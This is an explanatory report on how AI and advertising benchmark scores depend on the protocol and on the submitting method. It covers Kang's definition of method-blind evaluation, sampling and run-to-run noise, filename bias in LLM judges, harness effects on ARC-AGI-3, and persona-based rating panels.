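# Whether benchmark scores depend on the method used to query the benchmark

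## How a benchmark turns a submission into a score

A benchmark is a standard test that scores a system or a piece of work. Benchmarks are most familiar from artificial intelligence, where companies usually publish a new model's scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, but a panel of consumers who rate advertisements serves the same purpose. Besides the thing tested, the score may depend on who submitted it, how many times they had tried before, and how the testers ran and marked the test, though people tend to read the score as a fact about the thing itself.

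Benchmark scores matter to businesses and governments. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies promote new models with coding scores and that their customers use the same scores to choose products. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) remark in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a reported gain of 3% might justify a deployment affecting millions of users. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST expects evaluation reports to inform government and business purchasing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators.

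### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose two systems, A and B, each write advertising copy for the same product and submit it to a benchmark. The benchmark's operator shows each text to 50 raters, asks each rater to rate it from 0 to 10, and returns the mean rating.

The text is the *submission*, what somebody hands over for scoring. In other tests the submission is a model, or an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. (Some papers say "artifact" instead of "submission".) The *submitting method* is the person, laboratory or algorithm that produces submissions and may revise them after seeing scores. Suppose that A's developers send in one text and stop, while B is a program that sends a text, reads the mean, rewrites a sentence and tries again, twenty times. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*,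 models every submitting method as a loop like B's, with A's loop running only once.

Kang also divides up the benchmark's side. The *panel* is the population from which the raters come, which might be adults in New York or adults in Jakarta. The *instrument* is the procedure that turns one rater's view of one text into a response, so here it consists of the wording of the question and the 0-to-10 scale. The *aggregation rule* combines the responses into one score. In symbols, the operator draws L raters from the panel, rater number i returns a response Zᵢ to the submission, and the score is

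o = Γ(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_L)

where L is 50 and Γ is the mean. Because each call to the benchmark brings a fresh draw of raters, a text does not have one score. It has a distribution of possible scores, and the operator reports one value from it.

Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. The operator changes the instrument by asking the same people whether they would click on the advertisement instead of how good they think it is, and changes the aggregation rule by reporting the median. The *protocol* is everything about how the test is run and marked except the submission. It includes the panel, instrument and aggregation rule, as well as smaller matters such as the order in which raters see the texts and whether they are told who wrote each one.

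Kang describes a real benchmark close to this example. It tests TextBO, a program that improves the prompts from which an image model makes advertisements. A large language model (LLM) receives one real person's survey answers and rates the advertisement from 1 to 5 as that person might. It does this for 200 such personas, and TextBO receives only the mean rating. The panel is the population of simulated consumers, and the instrument is the LLM with its instructions. The testers calculate each rating as an expected value from the probabilities that the LLM assigns to the five marks, so individual ratings are not whole numbers.

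### Tests without a panel

Many AI benchmarks have no raters. The table sets the advertising test beside three common kinds of AI test.

| | Advertising copy | Multiple-choice test | Coding-agent test | Open questions with an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | A text | A model | A model, or a model with its tools | A model |
| Tasks | One product brief | A fixed set of questions | A fixed set of software faults | A fixed set of questions |
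| Panel | The population of raters | None | None | One judging model, or several |
| What produces each response or item result | Question and 0–10 scale | Program that finds the chosen letter and checks it | Test suite run on the altered code | Judge's instructions and rubric |
| Aggregation rule | Mean mark | Share correct | Share of tasks solved | Mean mark or share accepted |

GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of 198 difficult science questions, each with four options. The procedure is simple. A template tells the model how to answer, the question and options follow, and a short program extracts the letter from the reply. Even so, when the research group Epoch AI compared four popular implementations, it found that the instructions were worded differently and that the default temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, was 0, 0.5 or 1 depending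 on the implementation.

Coding-agent tests are marked automatically as well, but it is harder to say exactly what is being tested. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024 and retired in February 2026, gives an agent 500 reported faults in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. A language model cannot open files or run programs unaided, so it needs a *harness* (or scaffold), the software that gives the model tasks and tools, runs its loop and collects its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, from the agent harness, which lets the model act. Anthropic adds that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the agent harness and the model together.

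The agent harness can be part of the submission or part of the protocol, depending on what the developer entered. A company that enters a finished coding product submits the model and harness together. If the operator runs every model in the same plain harness, the harness is part of the protocol. Epoch AI considers both designs legitimate, the common harness for comparing models and the finished product for finding out what the best systems can do. The choice of harness can shift the result by as much as 15% for one model.

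Open-ended questions have no answer letter to extract, so testers often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or compares submissions using a rubric (a written grading scheme). Like a human rater, the judge can be inconsistent, and Anthropic lists variable output among the weaknesses of this kind of grading. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check the judge's marks against human marks on a representative sample. Some judges only decide whether an answer matches the reference, such as the "equality checker" whose prompt Artificial Analysis publishes.

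Where there is no panel, the sample of questions takes over as the main thing that could have come out differently. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model m as

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

which reads from the inside out. D is the set of questions, P turns them into prompts, I runs the model on the prompts, E extracts and marks the answers, and A aggregates the marks. Kang's scheme starts from a finished submission and describes the judges, while this one starts from the questions and needs no judges. Plenty of tests call for both. If the advertising benchmark asked for copy for twenty products, its score would rest on a sample of products as well as a sample of raters, and adding raters would do nothing about an unrepresentative choice of products.

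The aggregation rule can change a score substantially. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding model called DeepSWE-preview repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average first attempt. From the same runs, the score is 52.9% if a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, and 15.5% if all five must succeed.

### Two senses of "method"

"The method used to query a benchmark" can mean the submitting method, which produces submissions and requests their scores. B's twenty rounds of rewriting are an example. The phrase can also mean the procedure for presenting the benchmark's task to a system, which is part of the protocol. A tester who rewords the instructions of a multiple-choice test changes this procedure. This report covers both and refers to each by its own name.

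The confusion arises partly because "query" can mean either a developer requesting a score from the benchmark or the benchmark's software requesting an answer from the model. NAAIMES uses the word in the second sense when it defines the evaluation protocol as the full set of operational procedures, including "how models are queried".

A deeper reason is that the same components can belong to either the submission or the test protocol. Kang lists prompts, the rules for choosing words, and policies for using tools among the things a submitting method may tune. NAAIMES counts prompt format and the settings for generating answers as the evaluator's decisions. Both are correct, because a prompt is part of the submission when the developer supplies it and part of the protocol when the tester does.

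Sometimes one team does both jobs. NAAIMES recommends capability elicitation, in which the evaluator tries different prompts and settings on a model and adjusts them based on the results to find out what the model can do at its best. The evaluator is then running a submit-and-observe loop. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another, and describes failure to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

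A benchmark may treat every submitter alike and still return a different score under a different prompt, so the two kinds of dependence need separate evidence. Loosely, an evaluation is method-blind if nothing about the submitter or its earlier attempts affects the score. A method-blind evaluation can still use a badly chosen protocol.

### Noise

Suppose A's text averages 6.8 and B's averages 7.3. Another 50 raters might have reversed that gap, a possibility to consider before asking whether B's twenty attempts or some feature of the protocol explains it.

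The *standard error* measures how far a score typically strays from its long-run average by chance. For a mean, it is the standard deviation of the individual marks divided by the square root of the number of marks. If 50 raters' marks for a text have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√50, or about 0.28. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual rule that a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A's interval runs from roughly 6.2 to 7.4, which includes B's score.

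If different raters mark each text, the difference between the two scores is less certain than either score alone. Its standard error is √(0.28² + 0.28²), or about 0.40, so the gap must reach nearly 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and half a mark is well below that. Having the same 50 people mark both texts helps, because a rater's harshness lowers both scores and cancels out in the difference. If their marks for the two texts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.28 and the gap needed falls to about 0.55, which is still slightly more than half a mark. Halving a standard error takes four times as many raters.

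The number of raters needed to tell two texts apart depends on how much the texts differ in quality. For the TextBO benchmark, Kang estimated how many simulated raters were needed to distinguish an advertising prompt from a version one edit better. The estimates ranged from 46 to 1,303 across eight products, but the benchmark used 200 raters for every product.

The same arithmetic applies to tests marked right or wrong, with questions in place of raters. Scores on these tests are percentages, and differences between them are in *percentage points*. A rise from 50% to 52% is 2 percentage points, or 4% of the earlier score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, a model scoring 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. When Epoch AI ran one model with various prompts and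 temperatures, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This error arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly, with no randomness in their answers. The second model did better on those questions, but it is not reliably the better model, because another 100 questions of the same kind could easily have moved either score by 5. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

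Models also vary from one run to the next on identical questions. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three coding models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One configuration of the strongest model averaged 63.5% and ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the spread, because small differences in how the hardware orders its calculations are enough to change a word. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then led to different solutions. A 2-point gain measured in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

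Rerunning the test and averaging the scores reduces run-to-run noise, but not the noise from which questions were sampled. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part when two models are compared on the same questions, so repetition is often worthwhile. But it can require many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by Bjarnason and colleagues' power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

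Leaderboards seldom account for this. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for such calculations. It re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

However, larger samples do not remove a bias that shifts every response in the same direction. If every rater sees a label naming the author, and the label lowers a text's rating by half a mark, then 5,000 raters will give a very precise estimate of the lowered mean. An effect of method is this kind of shift, and with a panel of 50 it can easily be smaller than the noise.

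## What method-blind evaluation means, and hard cases

Under method-blind evaluation, a method can affect the score only through the text it produces. B's program rewrites its advertisement twenty times, so its final text will probably score higher than A's single attempt. That difference is legitimate if the rewriting made the text better, but the benchmark would be at fault if A could have submitted the same words and received a lower score.

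### One rule for every submitter

Let wₜ be the submission in round t and oₜ the score that the benchmark returns for it. Let Iₜ₋₁ be everything the submitting method M knew before that round: its earlier submissions, their scores, and whatever data or trained models it started with. Kang calls an evaluation method-blind if a single rule Q exists such that

P_M(oₜ ∈ R | Iₜ₋₁, wₜ) = Q(R | wₜ)

for every submitting method M, every round t and every range of scores R. Q is a *Markov kernel*, which here means a rule that gives each possible submission its own probability distribution over scores. The left side is the chance that the score falls within R, given the submission, the submitter and the history. On the right side, only the submission remains. (Parts of the paper call the same condition "algorithm-blind", and the machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper under another title,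 *Simulating Field Experiments for Method Testing*.)

Suppose B's final text has a long-run average of 7.3 and a standard error of 0.28. A fresh panel of 50 raters will give it an average of 7.6 or more about one time in seven. Under method-blind evaluation, that chance is the same whether A or B submits the text, in round 1 or round 20, after a run of good scores or bad ones. Kang regards this independence as the minimum anyone should require of a benchmark, because without a single Q a submission has no score distribution of its own.

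Statisticians call this property *conditional independence*. Once you know the text, knowing who sent it and how earlier rounds went does not help you predict the score. Without the text, that information can help. If you know only that a score comes from B's twentieth round, you should expect a high one, since B has had nineteen chances to improve. The definition allows this because the history affects the score only through the text.

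A benchmark can break the condition even if no one looks at a name. Suppose the operator keeps the same 50 raters for all twenty rounds, and they happen to be 0.3 of a mark more generous than the population. B's early scores then carry information about the raters' generosity, so they help predict later scores even for someone who has read the later texts. Kang's proof that an ordinary panel evaluation is method-blind relies on the operator drawing new raters for each call.

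The definition applies to each score the benchmark returns, not to a developer's choice of which score to publish. If B submits the same text twenty times and publishes only the best result, all twenty scores can satisfy the definition even though the published one is too high. The definition also doesn't require the operator to let everyone submit equally often.

### What failures look like in the scores

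Blindness can fail when raters know who submitted a text, how it was produced, or what was submitted in earlier rounds. Raters who know that A's company pays for the panel may favor A. If the operator labels B's text "AI-generated", raters may mark it down. Raters who have read nineteen versions of B's advertisement may be tired of it by the twentieth. Each of these causes can alter the scores in several ways, some much easier to notice than others.

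The simplest case is a constant shift. If the AI label lowers the score of every text that carries it by half a mark, B's twenty versions keep their order, so B's program can still find its best text. But the comparison with A is wrong by half a mark.

A shift can also vary from one submission to the next. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three LLM judges to mark identical documents under different filenames. One judge, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, marked an exam answer 0.24 higher when the filename credited "Chen" instead of "Sergey", and a book extract 0.35 lower. The average shift over all four documents was only −0.05, but changing the name on both the exam answer and the book extract altered the gap between them by 0.59 of a mark. Shifts of this kind can reorder texts that carry the same label, so even a program that compares only its own drafts can rank them wrongly.

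Sometimes the spread of the scores changes. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the exam answer's marks had a standard deviation of 0.22 under a neutral filename and 0.42 under one that credited Claude. The average also rose, from 3.56 to 4.25, but a change in spread alone would violate the definition, because Q describes the whole distribution. A larger spread helps anyone who can resubmit and keep the best score. If the noise is bell-shaped, the best of twenty scores for one text lies about 1.9 standard deviations above its average, which adds 0.4 of a mark at the smaller spread and 0.8 at the larger.

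Finally, scores can drift over the rounds. If tired raters take off 0.02 of a mark each time, B's twentieth text loses 0.38 compared with its first, which could hide a real improvement. The aggregation rule can also cause drift. Some leaderboards use *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser, and takes fewer if the winner was already rated higher. When these ratings are updated game by game, they can depend on the order of the comparisons. If two models start at 1000 and play each other twice, with at most 32 points at stake per game, the one that wins and then loses ends on 998.5, and the other ends on 1001.5. To avoid this problem, *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on questions about scientific literature, fits its ratings to all the comparisons at once using the *Bradley-Terry model*, which estimates each competitor's strength from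 the pattern of wins and losses.

### A requirement on the protocol

Human judges are not naturally method-blind. Kang cites experiments in which people rated the same advice differently when it carried an AI label. Kang therefore treats blindness as a design requirement that the benchmark's operator must enforce or at least audit. A rater with a strong prejudice against machine writing can still serve well on a method-blind panel if the operator never reveals which texts a machine wrote. Popov likewise suggests scrambling the metadata before an LLM judge reads a document.

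The difficulty of method-blind evaluation depends on the kind of test. Kang considers the requirement most realistic in A/B tests, where a company shows different versions of a page or advertisement to different customers and records what they do. The customers seldom know which method produced the version they see, and their clicks don't rate whoever made it. The requirement is more likely to fail with panels that give explicit ratings, because a brand name or a rater's beliefs about AI can be enough to change a rating.

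Enforcement also has a logical advantage over auditing. The definition covers every possible submitting method and history, so an audit can find violations, but no finite number of checks can rule them out. An operator who removes names and draws a new panel for each call has a reason to expect no violations. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has written rules for this purpose. It aims to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or machine, and staff with a personal interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize also warns laboratories not to use the evaluations as a development tool, which limits how much history a submitter can build up.

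### Hard cases

Suppose B's advertisement contains the words "as an AI language model" and the raters dislike it for that reason. Kang says in a footnote that this is not a violation, because the penalty depends on the submission itself. That seems right, since A would get the same penalty for the same words and B can avoid it by deleting them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models weigh messages from different sources, distinguishes *claimed* from *authenticated* provenance. Claimed provenance is what a text states about its own origin, which anyone who can write the text can include. Authenticated provenance rests on something outside the text, such as a cryptographic key that the writer does not have. Kang's problem cases likewise involve facts from outside the submission, such as a model's name, the submitter's identity or the time of submission.

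By this reasoning, an evaluation would stay method-blind if the operator ran every text through an AI detector and showed raters the verdict, because the verdict depends only on the text. If the operator copied the same verdict from the entry form instead, the evaluation would not be method-blind, although the raters would see an identical label.

Popov's filenames are a borderline case. The service that passed Popov's requests to the judges removed the names of uploaded files, so Popov typed each filename into the prompt with the document, and the judge received both as one piece of text. The filename is still best treated as attached provenance, because whether it belongs to the thing under test matters more than where it appears in the prompt. Popov asked for a mark for the document's writing, and the document was the same every time.

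A *recognisable style* raises a similar question even without a label. Raters may guess from the rhythm of the sentences that a machine wrote B's text, and mark it down. This is still method-blind, since anyone who submitted the same sentences would be treated the same way. It stops being method-blind if the raters have learnt to spot B's style from its earlier entries, because then B's history affects its score. An LLM judge is still method-blind if it favours its own way of writing, but not if it favours its own name. Popov measured both effects in a second experiment with 90 texts written by LLMs. When filenames were neutral, Gemini 4 Argon gave texts from its own model family 0.55 of a mark more than expected. Naming its own family in the filename, instead of a rival's, added 0.16. Only the filename effect breaks Kang's condition, though a benchmark's users may well care more about the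 judge's preference for its own family's texts.

*Ratings that depend on the current opponents* are harder to judge. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Although the voting is blind, a model's rating depends partly on which other models are being rated. Only the gaps between such ratings have meaning. *ArtifactArena* (2026), another benchmark based on head-to-head contests, sets the average rating to 1000 in every calculation, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose three models have ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900, and the operator replaces the weakest with a model 200 points stronger than the leader. Setting the average back to 1000 lowers the old leader's rating to 967, even though that model has not become any worse.

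Such a benchmark can be method-blind if its set of opponents is fixed, because the opponents are then part of the protocol and everyone faces the same ones. If the set changes, ratings from before and after the change follow different rules. The gap between two models rated in the same calculation is more reliable, since a shift in the average moves both equally, but it still depends on the Bradley-Terry model describing the contests well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, and showed that removals can violate Bradley-Terry's assumptions. The benchmark is plainly not method-blind if a developer's own earlier entries stay in the contest, because the developer's history then helps determine its opponents.

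*A judge updated mid-run* also violates the definition. Suppose another company hosts the operator's LLM judge and replaces the model between B's tenth and eleventh rounds. Q must be the same in every round, but a text submitted twice could now receive two different score distributions, even though nobody has favoured A or B. If A submitted its only text before the update, its score is not comparable with B's last one. The operator can freeze the judge's version, or declare a new benchmark and mark A's text again. Smaller changes to how the judge is served are harder to prevent. In Popov's first experiment, the calls to Gemini 4 Argon went through two different Google routes, and Popov found no significant difference between their marks.

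*A reused hidden test set* works like the panel that the operator kept for all twenty rounds. Every model faces the same questions, so a given model has the same chance of each score regardless of who submits it or what came before. The evaluation is therefore method-blind for accuracy on those particular questions. It is not method-blind for accuracy on all questions of that kind, because earlier scores carry information about which questions are in the set, and a developer can use that information to choose a model that suits those questions.

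An evaluation can pass Kang's test and still mislead if its questions have leaked. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes how a new model's first score can be inflated if its developer tested an earlier model on the same prompts and those prompts then entered the training data. The evaluation still passes because the trained model is the submission, and anyone who submitted it would get the same inflated score. ARC Prize admits some risk of leaks for its "semi-private" tasks, which testers must send to the laboratories' own servers. It requires the laboratories to keep no data, and replaces the benchmark with a new version roughly once a year.

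### Where the submission ends

The remaining hard case is a laboratory that runs the test in its own harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions, and its score compares the number of moves the agent needs with the number people need. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI argued that its settings better matched real use because its own products have them.

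The submission could be the model m alone or the pair (m, h), where h is the harness. If it is the pair, OpenAI and ARC Prize tested two different submissions, so different scores are unsurprising, and a single rule Q(score | m, h) can cover both. If it is m alone, the same model had one distribution of scores when OpenAI ran the test and another when ARC Prize did, so no single Q(score | m) exists and the evaluation is not method-blind. Kang's definition does not settle which description is correct, because it allows a submission to be anything from a single output to an agent with its tools. In the TextBO advertising test, the submission consists of the product brief, the prompt and the finished image.

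One objection to this freedom is that the definition would exclude nothing, because anyone could satisfy it by relabelling. If moving the harness inside the submission restores blindness, the same move should work on any violation. For example, the AI label lowers a text's score by half a mark, but if the submission is redefined as the text together with its label, a rule Q(score | text, label) exists. If the submission also includes the submitter's name, the date and the record of earlier scores, every benchmark becomes method-blind.

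However, relabelling changes what the score measures. Suppose a company is choosing between two advertisements and wants to know which text its customers will prefer. If the customers will never see a label, the submission has to be the text alone, and a label that changes the score is a violation. If the printed advertisement will carry the label, the company should test the text and label together. The boundary of the submission must match the claim the score is meant to support. Once the claim has settled that boundary, an evaluation can fail Kang's test, and relabelling cannot turn that failure into a pass.

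The definition also limits the trick. It applies to every submitting method, so a submission can contain only what any method could hand in. B can type A's name at the top of a text, so a typed name can be part of a submission. But because B cannot hand in A's verified identity, an operator who checks identities and lets them affect the marks cannot make the evaluation method-blind by calling identity part of the submission.

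AI benchmarks often don't state what claim a score supports. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that people read one agent score in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress on the benchmark, and as a property of the complete agent. They consider only the last well defined. They also answer the objection that separating a model from its harness is artificial because customers always use the two together. They accept this for anyone deciding which agent to deploy, but someone who ranks models is making a claim about models and has to hold the harness fixed or vary it deliberately. Even with a fixed harness, the results support only a ranking of models in that harness.

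ARC Prize now uses both boundaries, and labels and reports the two results separately. Like Epoch AI, it accepts both designs as ways to answer different questions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses the provider's own memory management features. Comparing one company's 99.9% with another company's standard score would therefore compare an agent with a model.

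Counting the harness as part of the submission also requires a rule about what the harness may contain. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% in a known game environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained the strategy. The 97.1% may be a method-blind score for the model and harness together, but it is not evidence that the model can learn new games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are open to all customers. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers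 report the settings and the cost.

A common harness does not remove every difficulty, because harnesses differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes three levels. At the first, the harness takes every critical step and the model only fills in templates, so models get high scores and tie. At the second, the harness does the mechanical work and the model decides whether to retry or skip after an error. At the third, the model does everything and differences between models appear, but it is unclear from a weak model's score whether it made a bad decision or miscopied the results. All three levels can be method-blind with the model as the submission, but a tie at the first is still poor evidence that two models are equally able.

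## When replacing the evaluator only changes the panel

Testing advertisements on real customers is slow because a company has to approve the experiment, engineers have to build it, and weeks may pass before enough people have seen each version. An LLM playing a customer can rate the same advertisement in seconds. The description of the customer, called a *persona*, may be a line about age and occupation or, as in the TextBO benchmark, a real person's answers to hundreds of survey questions. Researchers call a persona a *digital twin* if it copies one real person.

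Suppose the operator of the advertising benchmark replaces its 50 raters with 50 personas. Kang asks when this swap only changes the population of judges, as moving the test from New York to Jakarta would. Such a move may raise or lower scores, but the rules of the test stay the same.

### Why matching scores cannot settle the question

Kang argues that scoring the same advertisements with people and personas to see whether they agree doesn't test whether the swap only changes the population. Suppose A's text averages 6.8 in New York and 5.9 in Jakarta, while B's averages 7.3 and 5.4. B wins in New York and A wins in Jakarta, although the operator changed only the raters. A swap can therefore be a mere change of population even if people and personas disagree.

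Agreement is not sufficient either. The new software might also tell the LLM who submitted each text, and the personas' scores could still match people's on every text in the check if all those texts came from the same submitter. Or the human benchmark might send developers only the mean rating, while the persona benchmark sends all 50 ratings. Even if the means had identical distributions, developers would learn much more from the persona benchmark.

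A company that wants to know what its customers will like still needs the personas to agree with those customers. Kang leaves that question to experiment and asks only whether replacing the evaluator preserves the rules for how developers submit work and receive scores.

### Literal and interface-level panel change

A *literal panel change* replaces the panel P with another panel P′ but keeps the instrument I, the aggregation rule Γ and the number of raters L. The operator asks the same question on the same scale and averages the same number of answers, but draws the raters from a different population. Replacing raters from New York with raters from Jakarta is a literal panel change, provided that translating the question doesn't alter it.

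Replacing people with personas does not qualify, because it also changes the instrument. A person reads the question and marks a scale, whereas TextBO's judge reads a profile and assigns probabilities to five marks. Kang therefore defines a looser relation that considers only what the submitting method can observe. The method's record of submissions and scores is its *transcript*. Leaving aside whatever the method knew at the start, the probability of a two-round transcript on a well-behaved benchmark is

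P(w₁, o₁, w₂, o₂) = π₁(w₁) · Q(o₁ | w₁) · π₂(w₂ | w₁, o₁) · Q(o₂ | w₂)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the method's rules for choosing what to submit, and Q is the benchmark's rule for scoring it. Kang calls a swap "just panel change" if, for every submitting method and any number of rounds, transcripts on the old benchmark have this form and transcripts on the new benchmark have the same form with another scoring rule, Q′, in place of Q. This is *interface-level panel change*. Q′ does not have to resemble Q.

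### The theorem and its proof

Kang proves that replacing people with personas is an interface-level panel change if and only if both benchmarks are method-blind and satisfy *aggregate-only observation*. Under aggregate-only observation, the submitting method receives only the final score, without individual ratings, comments or information about the raters.

We can prove that the two conditions are enough by considering each round in turn. Because the method receives only scores, its next choice can depend only on the information it started with, its earlier submissions and their scores, which gives the factor π. Because the evaluation is method-blind, the score then comes from Q(o | w) regardless of what happened before. Multiplying the factors for all rounds gives the formula, and the same argument for the persona benchmark gives the version with Q′.

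For the other direction, we start from the formula and hold fixed everything up to the latest submission. The only remaining factor for the latest score is Q(o | w), so the score depends only on the submission, and the benchmark is method-blind. Aggregate-only observation follows directly, because the formula already bases each choice on past submissions and scores.

### What a leaked vote can do

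Kang's counterexample shows why it matters what the developer sees. Two judges each vote yes or no on a text, which scores 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. A developer can submit either a plain text or a daring one. One version of the benchmark has strict judges, who rarely vote yes, and the other has lenient judges, who usually do.

| | Strict judges | Lenient judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a judge votes yes to the plain text | 0.1 | 0.9 |
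| Chance that a judge votes yes to the daring text | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of disagreement on the plain text | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Chance of disagreement on the daring text | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 |

Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two versions apart. Suppose the benchmark also reveals the judges' votes. A developer submits the plain text and looks at one judge's vote. If the vote was yes, the developer submits the daring text next; if it was no, the developer submits the plain text again. With strict judges, the developer switches to the daring text one time in ten, so the average second-round score is 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.21. With lenient judges, the developer switches nine times in ten, and the average is 0.45. If the swap were an interface-level panel change, the two averages would be equal, because the scoring rules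 are identical.

The example proves that two benchmarks with identical score distributions can differ once a developer has access to the votes. Kang notes that permanent rater IDs can have the same effect. The leak does not give the developer in this example an especially high score, since submitting the daring text every time would average 0.48 on either version.

Persona panels make leaks tempting because they produce so much text. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), an advertising study at Amazon, had each persona write out its reasoning before giving a mark. Those comments would help a developer, but an operator who passed them on would break aggregate-only observation.

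### How much the theorem establishes

Kang concedes that the theorem can look almost tautological, because interface-level panel change is defined by a formula and the two conditions are the ones that produce that formula. This is clearer for aggregate-only observation, which the proof takes directly from the definition.

Whether a leak is a violation depends on what the operator has said the score is. Kang's aggregation rule may return anything, including the full list of votes. If the operator announces that the list is the score, developers again see only the score. The strict and lenient versions then have different scoring rules, and swapping one for the other counts as panel change.

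Kang's converse lemma, which states that no submitting method can distinguish an interface-level panel change from a literal one, has a more serious difficulty. Kang proves it with an artificial benchmark whose single judge is one of two possible panel members. Member 0 answers every text with a score drawn from Q, and member 1 with a score drawn from Q′. If the judge is always member 0, the artificial benchmark behaves exactly like the old one, and if the judge is always member 1, exactly like the new one. Only the panel differs between the two cases, as a literal panel change requires. But each "member" stands for a whole benchmark, with its own raters, question, scale and averaging.

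The same construction covers swaps that don't replace one population with another. The operator could keep the New Yorkers and ask how annoying the advertisement is instead of how good. It could also report the median instead of the mean, or replace the raters with a program that converts the number of words into a mark from 0 to 10. All these benchmarks are method-blind, so if developers see only the score, the theorem classes each swap as panel change. Kang says the artificial benchmark isn't meant to mirror the real ones, but the comparison with Jakarta suggests a population of people with their own tastes, which the theorem doesn't require.

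A guarantee about the submitting method still holds. A program such as TextBO, which needs only one number for each advertisement, can run on either benchmark without modification. If someone has proved that such a program finds a good text under any scoring rule, the proof also covers the persona benchmark, although "good" then means good according to the personas. The theorem also gives operators two things to check, what the benchmark reveals and whether anything besides the submission affects the score. Kang argues that these checks replace an ambiguous debate about whether personas "match" people. They do for someone studying optimisation programs, but a company choosing an advertisement still needs that debate.

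Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe another problem that the theorem cannot be used to detect, which they call *user drift*. In their example, a persona described only as a 30-year-old man talks to one of two health-coaching programs. If the coach uses technical language, the LLM may infer that the man is a serious athlete and answer as one. If the coach speaks in general terms, the LLM may play someone less active. A real man's habits would be the same at the start of either conversation, but the simulated man's depend on which coach he meets. In the advertising test, the simulated judge's traits would likewise depend partly on the text being judged. This would not be a literal panel change, which requires the same population for every text, but it would still be consistent with the theorem because the score depends on the text alone.

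Lin and colleagues test for drift by asking personas about something the tested material could not have changed, such as their race. If 30% of personas say they grew up in a city after seeing A's advertisement and 50% say so after seeing B's, the two groups evidently represent different people. Lin and colleagues found drift in several major model families. Adding relevant details to the personas reduced it, but less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

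### How many judges a comparison needs

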